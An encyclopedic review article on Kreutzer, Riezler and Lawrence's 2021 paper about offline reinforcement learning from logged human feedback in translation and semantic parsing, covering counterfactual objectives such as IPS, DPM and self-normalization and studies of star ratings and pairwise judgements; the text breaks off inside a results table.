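# Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2021) on offline reinforcement learning from human feedback

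## What the paper argues and the problem it sets

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2021), a seven-page workshop paper by Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and Carolin Lawrence, is about how translation systems, chatbots and similar programs can learn from their users' reactions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves from rewards for its own outputs, without seeing the correct answer. "Offline" means, roughly, that the rewards come from a stored record rather than from users who react while the program trains.

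Companies that run language systems already collect ratings, clicks and corrections in bulk. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence say companies mostly use this feedback once, to decide whether to keep or replace the system, and then forget it. The authors want it used for training, and they think the training should happen offline because changing a live system in direct response to its users is too risky.

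### Origins and authorship

The argument goes back to July 2019, when Riezler published a blog post at Heidelberg University, *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. He was answering *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, in which Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) list nine obstacles that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use, including training from fixed logs, safety constraints and poorly specified rewards. Riezler accepted the list but thought they had badly underestimated the human factor. Rewards in a video game are exact and free to collect, whereas people's judgments of translations are sparse and often ambiguous.

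Several passages in the post recur almost word for word in the paper, which Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence posted in November 2020 and presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its title then was *Learning from Human Feedback: Challenges for Real-World Reinforcement Learning in NLP* (2020), where NLP stands for natural language processing. They revised it in June 2021 and gave it its present title for the Workshop on Structured Prediction for NLP, held that August with ACL, the main computational linguistics conference.

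Citations shorten the author list to "Kreutzer et al.", which is slightly misleading because, according to a footnote, all three contributed equally and randomized the order of their names. The paper is a review and reports no new experiments. Most of its favourable evidence comes from studies that one or more of the three had published in 2017 and 2018, so its claims are only as strong as those studies.

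### The learning problem

A sequence-to-sequence task consists of turning one string of tokens (words or pieces of words) into another. Translation is the standard case. Summarization and dialogue have the same form, and so does semantic parsing, the conversion of a question into a database query. Kreutzer and colleagues treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over outputs y for an input x. The model writes from left to right, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

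$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and y_{<j} for the tokens already written.

The difficulty is the number of possible outputs. A translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens can produce 30,000^100 different strings of 100 tokens, which is about 5 × 10^447. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, estimate roughly 10^94 possibilities even for a twenty-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, and the learner gets to try exactly one. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, and in semantic parsing there may be only one correct query. An untrained model would therefore find nothing by trial and error. Developers first train the model on whatever pairs of inputs and correct outputs they have, which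 concentrates its probability on sensible strings, and only then train it with rewards.

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence turn to rewards because correct outputs are hard to obtain. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, worked with questions about OpenStreetMap, a public geographical database. Few people can write queries in its language. Asking workers for the answers instead is also impractical, since the database lists 951 hotels in Paris, too many to count for one training example. So Lawrence and Riezler converted each query that their system produced into plain statements, such as which town it searched, and had people mark each statement right or wrong. Marking the statements for one query took 16.4 seconds on average.

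The human raters judged one query per question and saw no alternatives. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever learns only what that lever pays. Users of commercial systems give the same kind of feedback. Someone who has just received a translation may rate it, but will not rank forty variants of it.

A company that stores such judgements ends up with a log of triples, each holding an input, the output shown and a reward:

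$$\mathcal{D}_{\log} = \{(x_t, \tilde{y}_t, \delta_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}, \qquad \delta_t \in [0,1]$$

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, a study at eBay, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used a log of this kind with 69,412 entries. In each entry, the input was an English product title, the output was its Spanish translation, and the reward came from shoppers' star ratings of the translation.

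The logged outputs come from a system whose policy, called the logging policy μ, may differ from that of the model being trained. The developer therefore has to estimate, counterfactually, how users would have judged the new model, using only their feedback on the old one. The log contains only outputs the old system showed, and correcting for that selection requires special training objectives.

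### Learning from live feedback

Most reinforcement learning for language had been online, updating the model after each judgement. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) describes this procedure as a loop. The learner receives an input, draws an output at random from its own distribution, receives a score for that one output, and immediately adjusts its parameters to make outputs with good scores more probable. The random draw matters because a learner that always returned its most probable output would never discover a better one.

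In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended the loop to neural translation. They adapted a French-to-English model, trained on European Parliament proceedings, to TED talks. Feedback alone raised its score by up to 5.89 points of BLEU, which measures the word overlap between a machine translation and a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

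No human gave any of this feedback. The experimenters computed each score by comparing the output with a reference translation hidden from the learner. Nguyen and colleagues did the same, but distorted the scores to resemble real ratings. In *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017), a web service simulated the user. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler conceded in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) that this line of research was still far from commercial practice. The case against live updating rests on the risk that users will sabotage the system and the harm of showing them the poor translations that a learner tries out. Experiments with simulated feedback leave out both problems.

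### The case against live updating

Kreutzer and colleagues argue in a few sentences that, when a production system collects judgements from its users, "it would be risky to directly update the model online". Some users will be hostile or inappropriate, and those who respond may not represent the rest. The paper's example, mentioned in one footnote and not analysed, is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had got it to produce racist abuse.

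They also worry that the algorithm may learn the wrong thing from honest feedback. A reward for a whole translation does not indicate which words earned it, and an algorithm that assigns the credit wrongly will reinforce mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues had this problem with an algorithm that had worked for earlier researchers, who could compute a reward after every word. When the only reward came at the end of the sentence, it gave no reasonable results, and they had to switch to another algorithm.

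Kreutzer and colleagues also warn about misleading ratings, but the two studies they cite support a milder warning. In the eBay study, star ratings proved too unreliable to learn from, but that training was itself offline. When Nguyen and colleagues gave their simulated ratings as much variance as they had measured among human raters, the gains from live learning shrank by about 30 per cent. Even with more noise than that, the models still ended up better than they had started.

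Misread credit and bad ratings, including malicious ones, are problems for offline learning as well as live learning. But a log gives the developer time to discard suspicious entries, train the model, and examine the result before anyone uses it. In a live system, a bad rating can change the model without any such check, and the changed model then produces the outputs that the next users judge.

The 2020 version emphasizes this practical side more, adding that live updates conflict with commercial limits on latency (the time a user waits for a response) and with the need to test each update before release. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler had given both reasons three years earlier. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the same pressure in industry generally, where the owners of a system usually demand a minimum level of performance before they allow a learning algorithm to be used on it.

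Others reached the same position independently. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) wanted a chatbot to learn from conversation without the risk that people would teach it harmful behaviour. They put models online, recorded the conversations, and then trained on the recordings. They acknowledged that offline training usually fails because the learner cannot explore and tends to overestimate future rewards.

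Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence argue for offline learning because it reduces risk, and they never claim that it produces better models. Their own work suggests the opposite. The eBay paper states that live learning "is expected to outperform" learning from logs because it explores, and the 2020 version describes a "gap between offline and online policy learning" that a good method should narrow.

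### Two senses of "offline"

The size of the gap depends on which of two senses of "offline" is meant. Training is offline in feedback if people have given all their judgements before it begins. It is offline in outputs if the model also trains only on outputs fixed in advance, not on new samples of its own. The live loop of Sokolov and colleagues is offline in neither sense, since each round produces a new output and a new judgement.

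Lawrence and Riezler's map parser is offline in both feedback collection and training. People judged a set of logged queries, and the parser then trained only on those queries.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) study an intermediate case, in which the human feedback is fixed from the start but the outputs are not. They collected human ratings of 800 translations and used them to train a reward estimator, a second model that predicts how a person would rate a translation. The translation model then generated new outputs, which the estimator scored. Lecture slides from Heidelberg University's *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) put the gain from this method at 1.1 BLEU, over a baseline of 27.0. Training directly on the logged ratings gained at most 0.5.

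The eBay paper contains a simulation that sets all three arrangements side by side. Sentence-level BLEU stood in for the user, and the figures are BLEU on test data:

| Training | Product titles | News, beam search | News, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 27.55 | 26.32 |
| Live feedback | 31.78 | 28.02 | 27.93 |
| Log only (offline in both senses) | 30.19 | 27.54 | 26.36 |
| Log and reward estimator (offline in feedback only) | 31.11 | 28.20 | 27.39 |

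One news column uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step of the translation, and the other uses beam search, which keeps several candidates open. Training on the log alone always did worse than training on live feedback, and on news it barely changed the starting model's score. Adding an estimator, which also brought in fresh samples, closed most of the gap, and in one column it slightly beat live feedback. The simulated feedback contained no noise or malicious input, so these results show how much performance offline training loses, but not how well it protects against bad feedback.

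Other work does not use "online" and "offline" consistently. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) also separates the two by when the rewards arrive, but it counts real-time scores from a reward model as online. By that definition the estimator method is online learning, although no human takes part once training has begun. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a scheme that is harder to classify. A developer trains on the old system's log, deploys the result, logs its behaviour and trains again. Each round is offline, but over the months the model receives judgements of its own outputs. The later dispute over preference training of large language models involves the same ambiguity.

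The distinction matters for Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence because the method they favour is offline only in its feedback. They recommend first learning a reward estimator from human judgements, which they consider the easier problem, and then using it to provide unlimited feedback on outputs that no user has seen. This is consistent with their case against live updating, because outputs that only an estimator scores cannot embarrass a company or mislead a customer, and the developer can still test the finished model before release. The remaining danger is that the translation model will learn from the estimator's errors as readily as from its correct judgements. Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much bias is introduced by replacing users with an estimator.

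## How to learn from a log without exploration

Kreutzer and colleagues describe several training objectives for a log of this kind. They write each one as a loss to minimize, which is the negative of an estimate of the new model's average reward.

### Inverse propensity scoring

The standard formula is inverse propensity scoring (IPS):

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} w_t\,\delta_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)}$$

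Each reward is multiplied by a weight w. The denominator of the weight is the propensity, the probability with which the old system showed that output. If the old system showed a translation 10 per cent of the time and the new one would show it 50 per cent of the time, each rating of it counts five times. On average this removes the log's bias exactly, because μ cancels:

$$\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\delta(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\delta(y)$$

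The cancellation only works if the old system gave some probability to every output that the new one might produce. It also gives the estimate high variance. If the old system gave an output a probability of 0.001 and the new one gives it 0.5, that output gets a weight of 500, so a single careless rating can swing the estimate. Developers often cap the weights, which lowers the variance but brings back some bias.

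Even with plenty of exploration, IPS can greatly overestimate a model's value in training. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, give an example with 𝑘 inputs and 𝑘 outputs, where the right output earns a reward of 2, any other earns 1, and the old system chooses at random. If no input occurs twice in the log, a model that copies the logged outputs gets an estimated value of at least 𝑘. With 𝑘 = 1,000, the estimate is at least 1,000, though no model can earn more than 2. They call it propensity overfitting when a model raises its score by inflating the weights instead of finding better outputs.

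### Why a deterministic log breaks it

A production system always shows its most probable output, so that output has a propensity of 1 and every other output has a propensity of 0. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides by the propensity, so it doesn't reweight anything in the log.

Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, prove that the missing information can be impossible to recover. Suppose there are two equally common inputs and two possible outputs, A and B. The old system answers the first input with A, which earns 0, and the second with B, which earns 1. The new system would do the reverse. Its answers might both earn 0 or both earn 1. The log would be the same in either case, however long it gets, so no method can determine from it which is true.

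Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cite the paper by Langford and colleagues and a second one as impossibility results for "exploration-free counterfactual learning". This overstates both. Langford and colleagues prove that no method can evaluate every new system from every log without exploration, but not that learning from such logs always fails. They also prove that a deterministic log is good enough if the old system's choices don't depend on the input, and they got plausible results on Yahoo advertising data that violated this condition.

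The second paper, *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* by Strehl, Langford and colleagues (2010), mainly shows that learning from a log without explicit exploration is possible. Over two days, a system that always shows advertisement A on Monday and always shows B on Tuesday behaves much like one that chooses between them at random. Strehl and colleagues estimate how often the system chose each advertisement and use these frequencies as propensities. Their method will not drastically overrate a new policy, but it will overlook a good one whose choices rarely appear in the log. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, considered this approach unavailable to commercial translation systems because they do not change often enough.

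Kreutzer and colleagues hope that varied inputs can substitute for exploration. A deterministic system always translates the same sentence the same way, but it may translate the German word "Bank" as "bank" in one sentence and "bench" in another. Ratings of many sentences therefore contain some information about which word fits where. Kreutzer and colleagues call this implicit exploration, and researchers had already seen a similar effect in online advertising.

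Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested implicit exploration by comparing a deterministic log with one in which the system had drawn its outputs at random. Only one of the six pairs of results differed significantly. This supports the idea, but the setting was favourable. They used phrase-based translation, an older technology that assembles sentences from stored phrases, and their learner had only 12 or 14 weights to adjust. With so few weights, anything it learns from one sentence carries over to all the others. That isn't guaranteed in a neural model, which has millions of parameters.

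### Deterministic propensity matching

The simplest response to a deterministic log is to set every propensity in the IPS formula to 1. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler call the result deterministic propensity matching (DPM):

$$\hat V_{\text{DPM}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)$$

DPM has low variance because no term can exceed 1, but its bias is large. A model's true value on an input depends on every output it might produce, and DPM includes only the one in the log, which in effect sets the reward of every other output to zero.

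Suppose a log contains three outputs for three different inputs, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If the new model gives each output a probability of 0.5, DPM's estimate is 0.3. If all three probabilities rise to 1, the estimate rises to 0.6, partly because the bad output has become more likely. A better model would keep the first two outputs at 1 and drop the third to 0, but its estimate is only 0.57.

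Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove the general result that IPS and DPM both reach their maximum when the model gives probability 1 to every logged output with a positive reward. For a deterministic log, such a model copies the old system.

DPM can still improve a model on the way to that maximum, as its gradient shows:

$$\nabla \hat V_{\text{DPM}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)$$

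With all probabilities at 0.5, training pushes the three outputs up with weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05. Because the outputs share the model's parameters, the two strong pushes can outweigh the weak one for a while. As a first remedy, Kreutzer and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the learning rate and stopping early. But the developer needs validation data to know when to stop, and in these experiments that data came with correct outputs.

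DPM is also sensitive to the zero point of the rating scale. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the example doesn't change the users' preferences, but it makes all three rewards negative, so a model gets the best DPM score by avoiding every output in the log.

### Self-normalization

The second remedy is to divide by the total probability that the model gives to the logged outputs:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_{t} \delta_t\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_{t} \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)}$$

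Statisticians call the denominator a multiplicative control variate. In the example, the estimate is 0.6 whether all probabilities are 0.5 or all are 1, so copying the log no longer raises it. Dropping the bad output raises the estimate to 0.85.

Unfortunately, giving the second output no probability either raises the self-normalized objective to 0.9. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that such an objective reaches its maximum whenever an output with the highest reward keeps some probability, however small, and all outputs with lower rewards have none. A model that gives the first output a probability of 0.01 and the other two zero therefore reaches the maximum, although users have rated almost none of what it produces. Lawrence et al. point out that the remaining probability may go to outputs that are worse than the logged ones.

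Both the benefit and the defect are visible in the gradient:

$$\nabla \hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_t \left(\delta_t - \hat V_{\text{SN}}\right)\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Training now compares each reward with the current estimate. At the start, that estimate is 0.6 and the differences are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5, so training lowers the probability of the bad output. But the estimate rises as the model improves. Once it reaches 0.85, a reward of 0.8 is below it, and training begins to lower the probability of a good translation.

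Kreutzer and colleagues add that self-normalization introduces a bias that "decreases as T increases". This is true of logs with exploration, where the average of the weights π/μ has an expected value of 1, so dividing by it removes random fluctuation and adds little bias. The proof by Swaminathan and Joachims requires the old system to give every output some probability, which a deterministic system does not do. With every propensity set to 1, the denominator measures how often the new model would repeat the old one's outputs, and more data will not bring that to 1. In the two-input example of Langford and colleagues, the new system never repeats an old output, so the self-normalized estimate is 0/0 for a log of any size.

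### One-step-late reweighting

The denominator also causes a practical problem. It covers the whole log, so an exact training step would require a pass through all the data, whereas neural networks learn from small batches. Lawrence and Riezler, whose parser trained on batches of 80 queries, computed the denominator only from time to time, using the parameters θ′ of an earlier version of the model:

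$$\hat V_{\text{OSL}} = \frac{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \delta_b\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y_b \mid x_b)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\theta'}(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)}$$

They call this one-step-late reweighting. The difficulty is that θ′ is fixed while θ changes, so the denominator is a constant, C, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \hat V_{\text{OSL}} = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \delta_b\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y_b \mid x_b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_b \mid x_b)$$

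This is DPM's gradient divided by C. It no longer has the term that subtracted the current estimate from each reward, which came from differentiating the denominator. In the example C is 0.5, so the weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05 double, and training still pushes up the probability of the bad output. The gradients that Lawrence and Riezler print agree with this derivation, as the subtraction appears under exact self-normalization but not in the one-step-late version. They concede that the method loses its "formal justification from the perspective of control variates", but maintain that it works in practice.

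Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence do not mention the concession. They give the one-step-late formula and say that self-normalization discourages low-reward outputs, which is true only of the exact version. They also say that self-normalization makes learning under deterministic logging feasible, and cite the semantic parser as proof.

For that experiment, nine people judged 995 queries about OpenStreetMap. A larger simulation covered 22,765 queries and generated the feedback by comparing each one with the correct query. The scores are F1, a combination of precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, and average three training runs:

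| Training | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised training on fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| DPM | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| DPM, one-step-late | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token-level rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level rewards, one-step-late | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, plain DPM significantly outperformed the starting parser, and adding one-step-late reweighting brought no further improvement. The best result came from combining the reweighting with token-level rewards, which credit the correct parts of a partly wrong query. This combination significantly outperformed both the starting parser and supervised training, but Lawrence and Riezler report no significant advantage over token-level rewards alone.

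This was also a poor test of whether reweighting stops a model from reinforcing bad outputs. A whole query earned a reward of 1 if every part was right and 0 otherwise. DPM already gives no weight to outputs with a reward of 0, so it hardly reinforces bad outputs even without self-normalization.

Reweighting did help in the simulation, by 1.1 points over DPM. Another of Lawrence and Riezler's checks suggests that the gain came from updating the denominator during training. Using token-level rewards, they computed the denominator once, kept it fixed, and got 63.82, practically the same as the 63.85 without reweighting. Recomputing it four times per pass through the data gave 64.41. Updating the denominator changes the size of the learning steps, which may well be useful, but Kreutzer and colleagues describe a different mechanism.

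Lawrence and Riezler used a validation set of 1,843 questions with known correct queries to decide when to stop training. That is almost twice the number of questions that people had judged.

### Subtracting the average reward

None of the rewards in these logs is negative, so DPM can give no weight to a bad output but cannot actively lower its probability. Kreutzer and colleagues treat this as a second kind of degenerate behaviour. Their first solution is to subtract a baseline, the running average of the rewards, from each reward. In the example the average is 0.6, and the weights become +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5.

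These are the weights that self-normalization produced at the start of training, but here the baseline stays close to 0.6, so the second output continues to gain. The best model under this objective gives the first two outputs a probability of 1 and the third a probability of 0, as it should.

In ordinary reinforcement learning a baseline reduces variance and adds no bias, because the model draws its own outputs and the subtracted amounts cancel on average. With a deterministic log they do not cancel, and the baseline changes what the model learns. Adding the constant β back in makes the change clear. The estimate for one input is then

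$$\beta + (\delta_t - \beta)\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t) = \delta_t\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t) + \beta\,\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)\bigr)$$

DPM assigns every unlogged output a reward of zero. With the baseline, each gets the average logged reward instead, which is a more sensible guess. But for a translation system, most alternative strings are gibberish, and the formula gives them the same reward as good unlogged translations.

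A baseline is also easy to compute in small batches, and it would restore the downward push that one-step-late reweighting loses. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, used a related method for logs with known propensities, rewriting the self-normalized objective so that neural networks could train on it in the usual way. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples self-normalization behaves like a baseline fixed at the new policy's value, and that the best possible baseline usually has a lower error. Their proof assumes known propensities and exploration, so it does not apply to deterministic logs.

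### The doubly robust objective

The other solution is to train a reward estimator on the log and use it to score outputs that no user has judged. The standard doubly robust formula combines such an estimator, written δ̂, with IPS:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\bigl(\delta_t - \hat\delta(x_t,\tilde y_t)\bigr)\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(\tilde y_t \mid x_t)} + \sum_{y}\hat\delta(x_t,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x_t)\right]$$

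The last sum is the estimator's predicted reward for everything the new model might produce, and the first term corrects it with the real reward. If the log contains exploration, the result is unbiased as long as either the propensities or the estimator is correct, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". When the estimator predicts rewards well, the variance is lower than that of IPS because the propensity weights multiply only the prediction errors, which are then small.

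With a deterministic log and all propensities set to 1, the expression in brackets reduces to

$$\delta_t\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x_t) + \sum_{y \neq \tilde y_t}\hat\delta(x_t,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x_t)$$

This objective uses the real reward for the logged output and the estimator's scores for all other outputs. It is the first objective that gives some indication of where to move the probability taken from a bad output. If the estimator scores an alternative translation of the third input at 0.7, training will favour it over the logged one at 0.1. But if that alternative leaves out a "not" and the estimator doesn't detect the omission, nothing in the log corrects the mistake, so one of the two kinds of robustness is lost.

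The version that Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence print has two further peculiarities. They present it as a combination of the estimator with IPS, but it contains no propensities. It also sums over samples drawn from the model, rather than over all outputs as in the formula above, yet still multiplies each sample by its probability, which counts the probability twice. An output with a probability of 0.8 should count four times as much as one with 0.2, but under the printed formula it counts sixteen times as much on average. This favours outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

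The experiments behind their recommendation used other variants. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler combined the estimator with self-normalization and called the result the doubly controlled objective. They also tried multiplying the estimator by a scalar, chosen to minimize variance. Their task was to adapt translation systems to new subject matter, with simulated ratings computed from reference translations. These are the changes in BLEU on test data:

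| Training | German–English talks | French–English news |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized DPM | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Doubly controlled | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| Doubly controlled, tuned scalar | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuning on reference translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

On the talks, the best method achieved about 70 per cent of the gain that reference translations would have given. It used a fairly crude estimator, which was off by 15 BLEU points on a typical sentence but nearly right on average. On the news data, the estimator helped little. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler did not test plain DPM, so their results do not show how much self-normalization contributed.

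They also tried to use a log to predict how well a finished system would score. This time the log contained exploration, because its 10,000 translations were drawn at random. The average errors ranged from 1 to 8 BLEU points, while the starting system and the one tuned on references differed by less than 3. A developer could not have relied on these estimates to decide whether to deploy a new model.

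In the simulated eBay experiment, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used DPM to train on the log alone and the doubly controlled objective to train with an estimator. Training with the estimator came close to live learning on product titles. DPM's gain of 1.8 BLEU disappeared when they shuffled the rewards among the translations, so it had come from the feedback and not from mere exposure to product titles. However, their "DPM" was self-normalized within batches of 30 and used a baseline, and their doubly controlled objective subtracted running averages where the formula subtracts the estimator's prediction. The method that came close to live learning therefore combined a baseline with an estimator scoring fresh samples, which differs noticeably from the doubly robust formula in the 2021 paper.

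The estimator's task was also easy, because a formula had produced the rewards it was learning to predict. Its predictions correlated with those rewards at 0.88. The correlation was 0.12 for star ratings from real shoppers.

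## Which human feedback can be learned from

The weak correlation for star ratings comes from the part of the eBay study that used real feedback. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues had about 148,000 individual ratings of the 69,412 product titles. They checked whether the ratings measured translation quality and whether a model could learn from them.

### Star ratings at eBay

Shoppers on a Spanish product page could hover over a translated title to see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. Half of the titles averaged five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). But the annotators also barely agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

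Product titles are hard to judge because most are strings of keywords. Shoppers gave the translation of a listing for bush beans one star, while the annotators gave it 4.66 on average. Shoppers may also have been rating the picture, the product or the whole purchase.

The model had not previously been trained on product titles and started at 28.38 BLEU. Training it on the star ratings with DPM left it at 28.19. Shuffling the ratings among the translations before training gave the same score, so the real ratings were no more useful for training than random ones.

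They then trained the model to imitate the logged translations, with much better results:

| Logged translations used | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 |
| All | 34.47 |
| Only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Random subset of the same size | 34.16 |

The last three scores do not differ significantly. The model gained six points by copying eBay's production system, which could already translate product titles. Data on which translations shoppers liked added no measurable gain. A company that trains its production system on that system's own log presumably can't expect a similar improvement, because the system would be copying its own translations.

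### Search queries as feedback

The feedback that did help came from shoppers' searches and clicks rather than from ratings. When someone searched eBay in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers could compare its wording with the query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock, and clicked on a title that called the lock a "cerradura". The query shows that the shopper would have called it a "candado".

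Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues kept 164,065 of these clicks, 15 per cent of the total, after discarding cases where the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong. Their reward credited each word of a translation that also appeared in the query. On its own, this reward would have taught the model to output only query words, so they also trained it to imitate the logged translations.

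The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 45.96 to 68.12 per cent. Imitation alone raised it to 63.21, so the query reward accounts for only about 5 of the 22 points. The reward also added 0.13 BLEU. The production system's own translations scored 65.33 on query words, so the model outperformed the system it was copying on this measure only with the reward.

In the 2021 paper, Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that implicit feedback of this kind may also be more pleasant for users, and they cite the chatbot study by Jaques, Shen and others as a second example. Jaques and colleagues found that people voted on replies too rarely to provide a good training signal, so they used signs of enjoyment in the conversation instead, such as laughter and positive sentiment. But human raters gave none of the resulting bots a higher total score than the supervised baseline,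 and Jaques and colleagues concluded that what to reward remained an open question.

### Ratings against pairwise comparisons

Star ratings might have failed at eBay because shoppers are careless, or because a five-point scale is a bad way to ask for their opinions. Many researchers believe that people judge more reliably when they choose between two options, an idea they trace to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested this belief in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*.

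They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice, to measure how consistent each rater was.

Kreutzer and colleagues summarize the outcome in the 2021 paper as an alpha of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for pairs. (Krippendorff's alpha is another agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) They conclude that the common belief that comparisons are easier "turned out to be false" for translation. But the two figures cover only the most self-consistent raters, 8 of the 16 and 5 of the 14. The full results look different:

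| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All raters, with standardized scores | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Without the most contested items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Standardizing puts each rater's scores on a common scale, which corrects for harsh and lenient raters. Pairwise choices offer no equivalent correction. Despite this advantage, agreement between raters was not significantly higher for standardized ratings (0.28) than for pairwise choices (0.24). Self-consistency was higher for pairwise choices, but that difference was not significant either.

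The 2021 paper also attributes the 0.39 to discarding translations that raters disagreed about, but in the original study that figure came from discarding raters. Discarding contested translations instead makes pairwise choices slightly more reliable than ratings. The students also found choosing slightly easier than rating, scoring them 5.7 and 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler originally called the reliability of the two methods "comparable", which fits their data better than the 2021 summary.

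More recent work with professional translators also found little difference between rating translations and choosing between them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same translators judge each text in three ways, using translations from systems of similar quality, including GPT-4. Alpha was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German when the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, and 0.24 for both when they chose the better of two.

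Agreement rose further, to 0.25 and 0.36, when raters marked errors in two translations side by side. They were also much more likely to mark a shared error in both. Seeing two outputs together therefore seems to help most when raters also have to point out what is wrong. Choosing between two translations without marking errors costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

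### Training reward estimators on ratings and pairs

The 2018 study offers better evidence for ratings when it comes to training. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained one estimator to predict the average standardized rating of a translation. For the pairs they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each translation a score r̂ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first:

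$$\hat P[y^1 \succ y^2] = \frac{\exp \hat r(y^1)}{\exp \hat r(y^1) + \exp \hat r(y^2)}$$

They tested both estimators on 1,314 new translations by comparing the predicted rewards with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a reference. The rank correlation had a strength of 0.22 for the estimator trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on pairs. Both are weak, but both estimators improved the translation model, as these BLEU scores show:

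| Training | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 | 27.0 |
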